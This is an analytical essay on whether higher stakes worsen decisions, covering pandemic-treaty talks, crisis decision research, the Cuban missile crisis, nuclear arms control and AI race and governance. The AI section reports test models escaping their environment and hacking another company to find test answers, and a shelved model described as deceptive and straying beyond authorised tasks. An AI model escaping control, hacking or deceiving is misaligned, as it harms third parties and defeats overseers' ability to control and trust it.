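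The September round covered more basic questions, such as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake, so high stakes can evidently be a reason to negotiate slowly as well as to hurry.

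In early November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That month's round also ended without a finished text. The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

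The number of countries alone doesn't explain why a deal on sharing pathogens is difficult, because WHO's members have made a similar one before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. Four years later, the members agreed on a framework for influenza under which companies that use the samples promise vaccines or other benefits in return. A deal covering every dangerous pathogen is harder because much more money is involved and a company can now often design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence without asking for a sample. After COVAX, poorer countries also have good reason to want enforceable contracts instead of promises.

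Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in 2027, the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States, which paid for much of the vaccine development in 2020, left WHO in January 2026 and is not taking part.

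## Do leaders decide worse as international crises become more dangerous?

An international crisis may last only days, with a few people in two capitals deciding how it ends, whereas a pandemic lasts for years and involves every country. If high stakes make people think badly, the effect should be clearest when those few people believe that a mistake could start a nuclear war.

### Threat rigidity

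In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that groups and organisations under threat fall back on habit, as stressed individuals are thought to. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, they argued that when an organisation's vital interests are threatened, its people take in less information from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people, closer to the top. Both changes push the organisation towards the response it has practised most. A foreign ministry that receives an ultimatum might stop consulting its regional experts, leave the decision to the minister and two aides, and reuse its plan from the last crisis.

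Staw and colleagues built this theory from other people's research and collected no new data. They also didn't think rigidity was always harmful, as Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out. If the threat is familiar, the practised response may be right. Weick attached much the same condition to his claim.

The later evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from companies. *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism* used a natural experiment in which courts in 14 US states rejected a legal doctrine that employers had used to stop staff from taking company secrets to a rival. Firms that now risked losing knowledge became less dynamic in their research and development, though the effect was weaker in firms with money to spare. But Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action*, found nearly the opposite among carburettor makers, which had a burst of innovation when a new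 technology threatened to replace their product.

One explanation for such differences is that people react to how well they think they can cope. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups that disagreed about a decision. People who experienced the disagreement as a threat, meaning that it seemed to demand more than they could manage, clung to their first opinions more and used information in a more biased way than people who experienced it as a challenge. A leader who has a plan may not experience even a huge danger as a threat in this sense.

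*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews four decades of work on threat rigidity. It concludes that researchers have often strayed from the theory's core arguments and still need to clarify which threats make organisations rigid. So although the theory is a reasonable guess about how governments behave in a crisis, the research on firms is weak evidence for it.

### Scoring how leaders think

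Presidents don't volunteer for experiments, so psychologists study their speeches, letters and recorded remarks instead. Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for how far a passage distinguishes several viewpoints and relates them to one another. These invented remarks about a naval blockade show how it works:

| Score | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees only one side | "The blockade must stay. Anyone who wants to lift it wants to surrender." |
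| 3 | Accepts two considerations but doesn't connect them | "The blockade puts pressure on their government. It also hurts families who have no say in this dispute." |
| 5 | Connects them, for example through a trade-off | "A tighter blockade adds pressure but hurts more families, so we should stop fuel and let food through." |
| 7 | Uses a general principle to explain when the connection holds | "Hardship creates pressure only where the people who suffer can influence the people who decide. An elected government might give way. This one won't, so tightening the blockade would add suffering and little else." |

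Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for passages that only hint at the next level.

Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain that researchers usually average the scores of at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each leader and period. Scorers train until their results correlate at 0.85 or better with an expert's. They judge the structure of the argument, so a speaker can't earn a 3 just by saying "on the other hand". Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, adds that researchers shuffle the paragraphs and, as far as they can, remove clues to who wrote them and when.

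The score measures how people think, not whether they are right. Neville Chamberlain's thinking was comparatively complex at the 1938 Munich conference, where Hitler outmanoeuvred him, while Winston Churchill's simple view of Nazi Germany looks much better in hindsight. Suedfeld and colleagues use examples like these to argue that simple thinking is sometimes best, especially against a stubborn or hostile opponent. A fall in complexity as danger rises would fit both Weick's mechanism and threat rigidity, but it wouldn't prove that leaders were deciding worse.

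### Crises that ended in war and crises that didn't

*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored the integrative complexity of leaders' messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and of Korea in 1950 ended in war. The Agadir crisis of 1911 (between France and Germany over Morocco), the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully. Complexity was lower in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, it fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

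The 1962 crisis was probably the most dangerous of the five. Both sides had nuclear weapons, yet their leaders' messages became more complex. This fits poorly with the thesis that larger problems get worse responses.

Five crises are too few to prove much, and it isn't clear what causes what. Simple thinking may lead to war, but a leader who has already decided to fight also has little reason to discuss the other side's point of view. Some evidence supports this second explanation. *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) found that a government's communications tend to become simpler before it launches a surprise attack, while the victim's do not. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) found that United Nations speeches about the Middle East became less complex in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956,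 1967 and 1973. Intelligence agencies might find such drops useful as a warning even if stress didn't cause them.

How long a crisis lasts may matter more than how dangerous it is. According to Suedfeld's "cognitive manager" model, people think in more complex ways when they first look for a solution to a hard problem. If the problem persists, they tire and look for a simple way out, such as attacking. For example, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's average complexity score fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army ran short of men and supplies. His score recovered as soon as he decided to surrender.

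Suedfeld acknowledges in his review *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010) that he or his students did most of the early research on integrative complexity. Morrison ran a much larger test in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (2023). He used software to score 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders, and had enough text to study 142 cases of a country's involvement in a crisis between 1918 and 2019.

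Leaders' language was simpler than usual in the two months before a crisis began. During crises, it was simpler when violence had set the crisis off (p = 0.03). But when a crisis threatened a country's existence or threatened it with grave damage, leaders' language was more complex, by 0.11 points after adjusting for each leader's usual level (p = 0.01). The difference is small, given that average scores ranged from 1.29 to 2.58 across the crises. Still, the scale thesis would predict the opposite, and this study tested the effect of stakes on more crises than any other study of leaders' language.

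The extreme scores are another reason not to treat complexity as quality. The United States had the lowest score in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, which led it deeper into the Vietnam War, but Britain had one of the highest at Munich.

Software may also score texts badly. Suedfeld found that human scores for Georgia's president closely followed the level of tension before and during the 2008 war with Russia, while scores from a word-counting program did not. Morrison used a newer program designed to imitate human scoring, but its scores are still approximations.

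Morrison's later dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, found that lower complexity in leaders went with more violence, hostility and deaths, but found no significant link between complexity and a country's success in the crisis.

### Do leaders say what they think?

All this research assumes that leaders' words reveal how they think. But a president may use simple language to look determined, or discuss both sides of a question to look reasonable while preparing an attack. The scores would then measure diplomacy instead of thinking.

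If stress simplifies leaders' thinking, both their public and private statements should become simpler as war approaches, but if they are putting on a show, only the public ones should. Suedfeld and colleagues list two studies that found the difference a show would produce and three that did not. One of the two, *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995), found that President Kennedy and his advisers made significantly more complex statements in private than in public.

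But complexity has also fallen during periods of social stress in the writing of people such as novelists and presidents of the American Psychological Association, who had no crisis to manage or opponent to intimidate. So stress probably simplifies thinking to some extent, but public speeches are a poor guide to how much it simplifies a particular leader's thinking.

### Does danger damage the decision process?

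Case histories offer a more direct test, because researchers can use them to check what leaders did before they decided. In their 19 crises, which took place between 1947 and 1973, Herek, Janis and Huth looked for seven faults:

- considering too few options
- considering too few objectives
- ignoring the risks of the preferred option
- searching poorly for information
- favouring information that supported the preferred option
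- failing to reconsider options they had rejected
- failing to plan for things going wrong

The link they found with outcomes held both for US vital interests and for the level of international conflict, as outside experts rated them.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, found that Herek, Janis and Huth's sources on the Cuban missile crisis were incomplete, although it was the best documented of the 19 crises. He also questioned their criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Changing the score of one crisis out of 19 would probably not overturn their result. The greater worry is that their sources for the other 18, which were less well documented, may well have been worse.

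Even if they were right, a link between faulty procedure and bad outcomes doesn't show that danger causes faulty procedure. Schafer and Crichlow tested this more directly in their study of 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded how each group was organised, how it handled information, and how much stress and time pressure it was under. Stress and time pressure made very little difference to the outcome or to how well the group handled information, but how the group was organised made a significant difference to the outcome.

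Studies of groupthink, Janis's term for a close-knit group's tendency to put agreement ahead of critical thinking, support the same conclusion. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) found that mistakes in handling information were associated with conditions including the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of methodical procedures. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes a study in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten historical decisions. They also attributed groupthink to faults in organisation and procedure, and found little evidence that a provocative situation caused it.

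If this is correct, a president could improve decisions more by changing how meetings work than by trying to keep everyone calm. Schafer and Crichlow extended their work to 39 cases under nine administrations in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* and again concluded that the process matters.

The evidence is not strong, though. A sample of 31 decisions could easily miss a moderate effect of stress, and few if any of those decisions carried as much danger as the Cuban missile crisis. Not every study finds a link between procedure and results, either. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) studied 30 teams facing crises at work and found that symptoms of defective decision making did not significantly predict how well the teams performed. One group of groupthink symptoms was even associated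 with better performance.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Few decisions have had higher stakes than President Kennedy's during the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The crisis lasted 13 days, until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would remove them. Kennedy is said to have put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

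Kennedy's advisers spent most of the first day's discussion on bombing the missile sites, perhaps followed by an invasion. Over the next few days, some advisers wrote a plan for a naval blockade while others wrote one for an air strike, and each group criticised the other's plan. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October. He later said that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he probably wouldn't have chosen as prudently.

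Janis treated the crisis as a model of how to avoid groupthink. Esser reports that Clark McCauley partly disagreed, arguing that the group made two decisions. It rushed to agree on a tough military response, which McCauley considered groupthink, and then thought carefully about which kind to use.

Guttieri and colleagues found that American leaders' thinking stayed moderately complex even at the most dangerous moments. Its complexity first rose as they grasped how important the problem was, then fell as their options narrowed and no solution appeared. This pattern fits the cognitive manager model better than a simple rule that danger damages thinking. Supposed hawks and doves had similar complexity scores.

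Kennedy and his brother Robert, the attorney general, were exceptions to the late fall in scores. Suedfeld and colleagues note that the brothers knew of a secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey later, and so still had a way out in mind. But the offer can't fully explain why only their scores didn't fall, because several advisers, including the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, also knew of it. Suedfeld and colleagues wrongly say that nobody else in the group did.

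Although the White House deliberated well, Kennedy didn't have control of the danger, partly because he didn't know how large it was. Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly 100 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against an invasion. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of them only in 1992. On 27 October American sailors dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

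Putting forces on alert also created new ways for things to go wrong. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

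Both sides can therefore cite the crisis as evidence. Optimists say that fear of nuclear war made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful, and that deliberation improved after the first day. Pessimists reply that the first reaction was simple and aggressive, and that the world survived partly by accident. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had favoured bombing, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

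The optimists have the better argument about how well leaders think. The Cuban missile crisis is a clear counterexample to the claim that extreme stakes always make leaders think badly. Eighteen months earlier, Kennedy and many of the same advisers had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion after much worse deliberation, with much less at stake. But Kennedy had learned from that failure, and in October 1962 he had nearly a week to think in secret, so higher stakes may not be the reason he did better. The pessimists have the better argument about safety, because even careful leaders can't correct a mistake they don't know someone is making.

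The decision that created the crisis also came before anyone felt much danger. Khrushchev faced no deadline when he decided to send the missiles in the spring of 1962, and he misjudged how the United States would react. As with COVID-19, one of the most damaging mistakes came while the problem still looked small.

### Nuclear arms control after New START

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made cooperation easier for a while. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and, together with Britain, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Later treaties limited their arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and about 12,000 in 2025.

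New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Russia blamed its suspension of the treaty on Western support for Ukraine, while the United States said Russia had no legal right to suspend it. American officials have also wanted to include China in talks, since it had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding more. China replies that its arsenal is far too small for it to join.

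The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it lapsed in 2026. A nuclear war would have been catastrophic in either year, so the size of the danger can't explain the change. Relations between the two countries, however, had become much worse between those years.

The number of actors may explain more. Suppose the United States and Russia each insisted on having at least as many warheads as the other two countries combined. If *A*, *R* and *C* are the American, Russian and Chinese totals, they would need

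$$A \ge R + C \quad\text{and}\quad R \ge A + C$$

Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2*C*, so both can be true only if China has no warheads. Two countries can settle for equal numbers, but with three, it may be impossible to meet all the demands that each government considers reasonable. Governments don't have to demand this much, since a country can deter two opponents without matching their combined total. But some American strategists argue that the United States needs a larger or different arsenal because it must now deter Russia and China at the same time.

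Without New START's inspections and data exchanges, leaders in the next crisis will know less about each other's forces. Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, but they can't easily show how many warheads a missile carries. The treaty would not have prevented every dangerous surprise, because it never covered short-range nuclear weapons like those the Soviet Union had in Cuba in 1962 without American leaders knowing.

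## Has the response to AI improved or worsened as the stakes have risen?

Only governments have nuclear weapons, but private companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for customers, staff and investors. Many of the people who build these systems think one could do catastrophic harm if it escaped human control. Two models show how adding competitors can make a disaster more likely even if each competitor thinks as clearly as before. Neither model depends on diffusion of responsibility, which seems to have made the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* less careful.

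### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

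A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

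$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If µ is larger than *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as *n* grows, because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway and so risks less by being reckless.

The table uses the paper's formulas to show the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5. A team that takes no precautions can make up for any gap in capability when µ is 1, but for only a fifth of the largest possible gap when µ is 5.

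| What each team knows | Two teams (µ = 1) | Five teams (µ = 1) | Two teams (µ = 5) | Five teams (µ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams and extra information usually raise the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks. But with five teams and a high µ, a weak team rarely wins, so adding teams makes the race slightly safer. When everyone's capability is public, the leader gives up more safety the closer the runner-up is, and the top two tend to be closer when there are more teams.

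In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to the table's first row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with each new model, which puts them closer to the last row.

The paper doesn't examine rising stakes, but its definition of enmity implies that making a disaster worse reduces the risk of one if the prize for beating rivals stays the same. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that *e* is 0.5. If the value of a disaster falls to −900, the gap between winning and losing to a rival is only 50 of the 1,000 points between success and disaster, and *e* falls to 0.05. With five teams and µ at 1, the risk drops from 60–72% to 0–31%, depending on what the teams know. But AI has probably raised the prize as well as the danger, and if both grow equally fast, *e* stays the same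 and the higher stakes don't help.

The model leaves out a good deal. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that developers need some safety to have a product that works, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The first point holds for everyday faults, such as an agent that deletes customers' files, but customers can't easily tell whether a product carries a small risk of catastrophe. The model also covers only one race with one winner, while real companies release new AI systems every few months and can learn from one another's accidents.

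Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals then copy the speed as well as the safety, which does more harm than good if even the best company's safety is inadequate.

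### The unilateralist's curse

More actors can also cause harm without any rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects them all. Suppose the step is harmful, and each of *n* people independently misjudges it as worthwhile with probability *p*. The chance that somebody takes it is

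$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each person independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 5% for one person, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. The most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. In Condorcet's jury theorem, larger groups are more accurate because the majority decides.

Suppose twenty developers each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If nineteen keep their models private and one publishes its model for anyone to download, nobody can undo the release.

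The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a slowdown works only when all twenty developers join, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it unnecessary, the slowdown fails 64% of the time. Having many developers can therefore make reckless steps more likely and restraint less likely.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing evidence, voting, and requiring a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated benefit needed to justify acting rises from 0 for a person alone to 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four. American microbiologists showed similar restraint in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did the following year.

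Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may be evidence against their view, because dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other cases, including Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983. It argues that people already face plenty of social pressure to conform. But people may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, and past successes are weak evidence about steps that could kill millions and can't be undone.

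Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. A researcher who is too optimistic about a molecule does little harm, because a drug must pass years of tests before it reaches patients. He makes exceptions for rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three.

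The formula also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all twenty developers relied on the same safety test, and it misled them 5% of the time, the risk would still be 5%. On the other hand, a company that stands to earn billions from a release may have much more than a 5% chance of misjudging it.

### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

If rising stakes damage people's thinking, forecasts of AI should have become worse as it became more important. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives four of the comparisons:

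| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
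| AI solving a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd, whose forecast for FrontierMath was already higher than most, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027.

The scoring has several limits. Todd chose which questions to discuss, and different groups answered different ones. Of five formal forecasts Todd made, three fell within the stated range of uncertainty, and one, for revenue, might still turn out too high. The forecasts also cover the same 18 months, so one unexpected speedup in progress would make many of them miss together. The misses therefore amount to far fewer independent mistakes than they seem to.

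Knowledgeable enthusiasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025, most of whom said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was slightly too high for a software engineering test (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when it was about 0.6%.

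Other experts' forecasts were much too cautious. In a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

The best-known predictions often erred in the opposite direction. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked only one correct. The four failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site looks for the loudest predictions, so its selection probably favors extreme ones.

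AI's effects on the world are also harder to predict than its test scores. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who expected rapid technical progress were right, but that the economic upheaval many of them predicted hasn't arrived. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on employment or total output so far, which is what most forecasters expected.

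None of this shows that thinking got worse as the stakes rose. Todd attributes the early errors partly to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, which is an ordinary forecasting problem rather than panic. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. However, these sources don't compare the same people's accuracy on equally hard questions before and after the stakes rose, so they are also weak evidence of improvement.

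### What governments and companies have done

The record of action is more mixed:

| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England | None |
| May 2024 | 16 companies make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul | None |
| February 2025 | The United States and the UK decline to sign the declaration of the Paris summit | None |
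| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitments to pause unilaterally | None |
| June 2026 | A US order seeks access to top models up to 30 days before release | Officially voluntary |
| July 2026 | Over 1,000 employees of AI companies ask for tools to control the pace of development | None |
| August 2026 | The EU gains powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models | Binding |
| September 2026 | Six technology executives sign a White House accord on safety, and OpenAI shelves a model | None |
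| November 2026 | Amodei proposes legislation to slow development | Proposal |

The summits focused mainly on safety at first and then moved away from it. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, the one in Paris was the AI Action Summit, and the one in New Delhi in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit. At the earlier Seoul summit, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep severe risks below limits they would set themselves, but nobody could enforce the promise.

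The EU now has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December, Reuters reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is too early to tell how well these powers work.

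The American approach has been less predictable. In May 2026 the White House cancelled the signing of an AI order after David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected. The order Trump signed in June asks developers to give the government early access and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

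Congress had proposals for a more formal system. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules just after the June order, and that two members of Congress from different parties released a draft Great American AI Act at about the same time.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The following week, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are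 calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories had not called for an immediate slowdown. They also didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one. His reasoning fits Weick's view that alarm does the least damage to people who have practised what to do.

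In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow their progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because more capable agents could do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both supported him, Musk in a three-word reply, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

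Governments were less receptive. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. Two weeks later, Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. At the same event, Trump said of the contest with China that "you're probably not going to have a second place", which is the single-winner assumption that makes the race model dangerous.

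The accord has obvious weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it isn't legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and decide what to test.

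In November, Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. It would let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead and that companies can build AI safely.

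Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but doubts they would have much effect without stronger enforcement. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He also says that companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might like a slowdown that preserves its lead. But that motive can't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also supported one, unless they thought saying so would do them no harm.

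Individual companies' restraint is also inconsistent. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments fits the race model, in which a company that stops alone may lose. But in September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported that it fell short in tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The race model doesn't predict this decision from a company in a close contest. However, the delay was short, since OpenAI released a newer version in November, and customers might not have wanted the shelved model.

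### Has the response gap narrowed?

People who think institutions are catching up can point to how much their capacity has grown. At the end of 2023, governments had declarations and companies had voluntary policies. Three years later, the EU can impose large fines, the US government has forced a company to withdraw models, and outside evaluators work within at least one leading company. Business leaders who once dismissed a slowdown now ask for one. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. If he is right, part of the delay was sensible.

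People who think institutions are falling behind reply that AI has grown faster still. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 16-fold, from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, to $100 billion in July 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, but the kinds of harm that companies must prevent have grown too, from a model giving someone bad advice in 2023 to a group of agents breaking into another company's systems in 2026 to look for answers to a test.

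Nobody can calculate a response elasticity for AI because there are no good figures for total spending on safety and oversight. Oversight might not need to grow 16-fold, since one good method of testing can serve every company. But the employees who signed the July letter say the necessary methods don't yet exist. The new powers are also mostly untested. So although the response has improved, the gap between it and the stakes has probably widened. Much of the evidence for this comes from people inside the industry, who know the systems best but also benefit when others think their products are powerful.

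The size of the danger seems to have increased support for action, but the number of competing companies and countries has made it hard to act. A slowdown has the same problem as a treaty that isn't self-enforcing, because each company can gain by staying out while the others slow down.

Warnings about large stakes could also make the response worse. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent, extremely powerful AI sped up the race by giving the companies free publicity and convincing the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. Trump's remarks about winning are consistent with this, but governments had commercial and military reasons to want AI even without the warnings.

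### Would heavier regulation be a worse response?

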